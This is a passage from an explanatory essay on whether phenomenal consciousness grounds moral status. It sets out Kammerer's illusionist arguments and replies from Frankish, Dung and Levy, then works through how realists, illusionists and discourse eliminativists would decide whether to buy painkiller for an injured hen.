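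His argument from indeterminacy assumes that introspection misleads us, so nothing is quite as our experiences seem to be. "Phenomenal consciousness" must then refer to whatever brain process usually goes with our judgements about our experiences. Suppose this is the process that makes information widely available in the brain. An octopus will have a process that is similar in some ways and different in others, and there may be no fact about whether it is similar enough to count. We would have to decide whether the term applies, as in Papineau's comparison with whale oil, but a decision about a word shouldn't settle how we treat an octopus.

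The argument from justification concerns how we know that pain is bad. Other moral beliefs are open to doubt (many ancient Greeks saw nothing wrong with slavery), but pain seems obviously bad as soon as we attend to it. If introspection misrepresents pain, Kammerer says, we should also trust it less about whether pain is bad.

That last step is open to question, because someone can be wrong about what a thing is and right that it is bad. Frankish's example is epilepsy, which people once thought was a divine affliction. They were wrong about its cause, but right that seizures are distressing. Kammerer can answer that nobody learned this by introspection, and that once we know introspection is unreliable, we need a reason to trust any particular belief it gives us. Frankish offers a reason in the case of pain, which seizes our attention, frightens us and makes us desperate for relief. He thinks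 these features make pain bad and reliably cause us to believe that it is bad, so the belief is justified.

Leonard Dung defended sentience against both arguments. According to Kammerer's *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Dung thinks our concept of consciousness may include enough truths about what consciousness does to pick out one definite property. Kammerer doubts this. He also says Dung defends only the claim that felt experience sometimes contributes to value. That claim is too weak to tell us whether a felt pain is worse than a very similar unfelt one, the kind of question we face when deciding how to treat animals and machines.

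Kammerer suggests that we could start from desires instead of sentience. On this view, pain is bad for an animal because the animal wants it to stop, sometimes very intensely. We can define desires by what they do, so scientists can study them in the usual ways, and our idea of them doesn't depend on introspection. Neil Levy similarly thinks we have less room to doubt that insects and their relatives have some other mental states than that they have felt experiences, and that these other states can give them much of their moral standing.

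A critic could say that it is just as hard to draw a line between creatures that have desires and those that don't, since bacteria swim towards food. Kammerer thinks there is a scale instead, from the simplest ways of valuing things up to human caring, and that more sophisticated desires count for more. But realists could then say that felt experience comes on a scale too, and that creatures matter more the closer their experience is to ours. Kammerer's best answer is probably his argument from justification, which leaves us without a good reason to think that this similarity is what matters.

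Kammerer also disagrees with Carruthers, who concluded that people can stop relying on sentience to settle moral questions and still keep their views about animals. Kammerer thinks that many of us believe animal pain is bad partly because we know from our own case how bad pain feels. If he is right that this knowledge is shaky, we need another reason to think that animal pain is bad.

### A hen with a broken bone

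Suppose a hen has a broken breastbone. She walks little and sleeps badly. When her keeper offers her two bowls of feed, one containing a painkiller, she learns to choose the medicated one, and then she walks more. The keeper wonders whether to go on buying the drug. These are her possible reasons:

| Reason to buy it | Realist | Illusionist | Discourse eliminativist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injury feels bad to the hen | Yes, if hens have felt experiences | No, if this means that the pain has a felt quality | May believe it, but won't offer it as a scientific finding |
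| The hen wants relief | Yes, though some realists think this matters less if she feels nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The injury stops her from walking and sleeping well | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The keeper knows from her own pains how bad pain is | Yes | Frankish says yes, but Kammerer thinks this reason is weaker than it seems | Yes, in everyday life |

All three can tell her to buy the drug, and two of the four reasons don't depend on whether hens have felt experiences. She can also keep saying that the hen is in pain. Illusionists use "pain" for the whole reaction, and discourse eliminativists object to the word only in science, if at all.

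The three views differ more if the keeper also has an injured crab and only one dose left. A realist might think there is an 80 per cent chance that hens have felt experiences and a 20 per cent chance that crabs do. If their pains would be equally bad, she should count helping the crab as a quarter as important, while accepting that the crab probably feels nothing. An illusionist, who thinks there is no hidden fact to guess at, would ask how hard each animal tries to escape, how long the injury disrupts its life and what it learns to avoid. She might also conclude that the crab's trouble matters a quarter as much, but she would mean that the crab has less of what makes pain bad, not that it probably has none. A discourse eliminativist could report the same comparisons but would need a moral view to decide how much weight to give each.

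Suppose a salesman offers the keeper a drug that removes only the felt quality of pain. The hen would still limp, sleep badly and want relief. Dualists would have some reason to hope the drug worked, though nobody could find out whether it did. Illusionists and physicalist realists would both say it couldn't do anything, because they don't believe the hen has a felt quality that could vanish while everything in her brain stayed the same.
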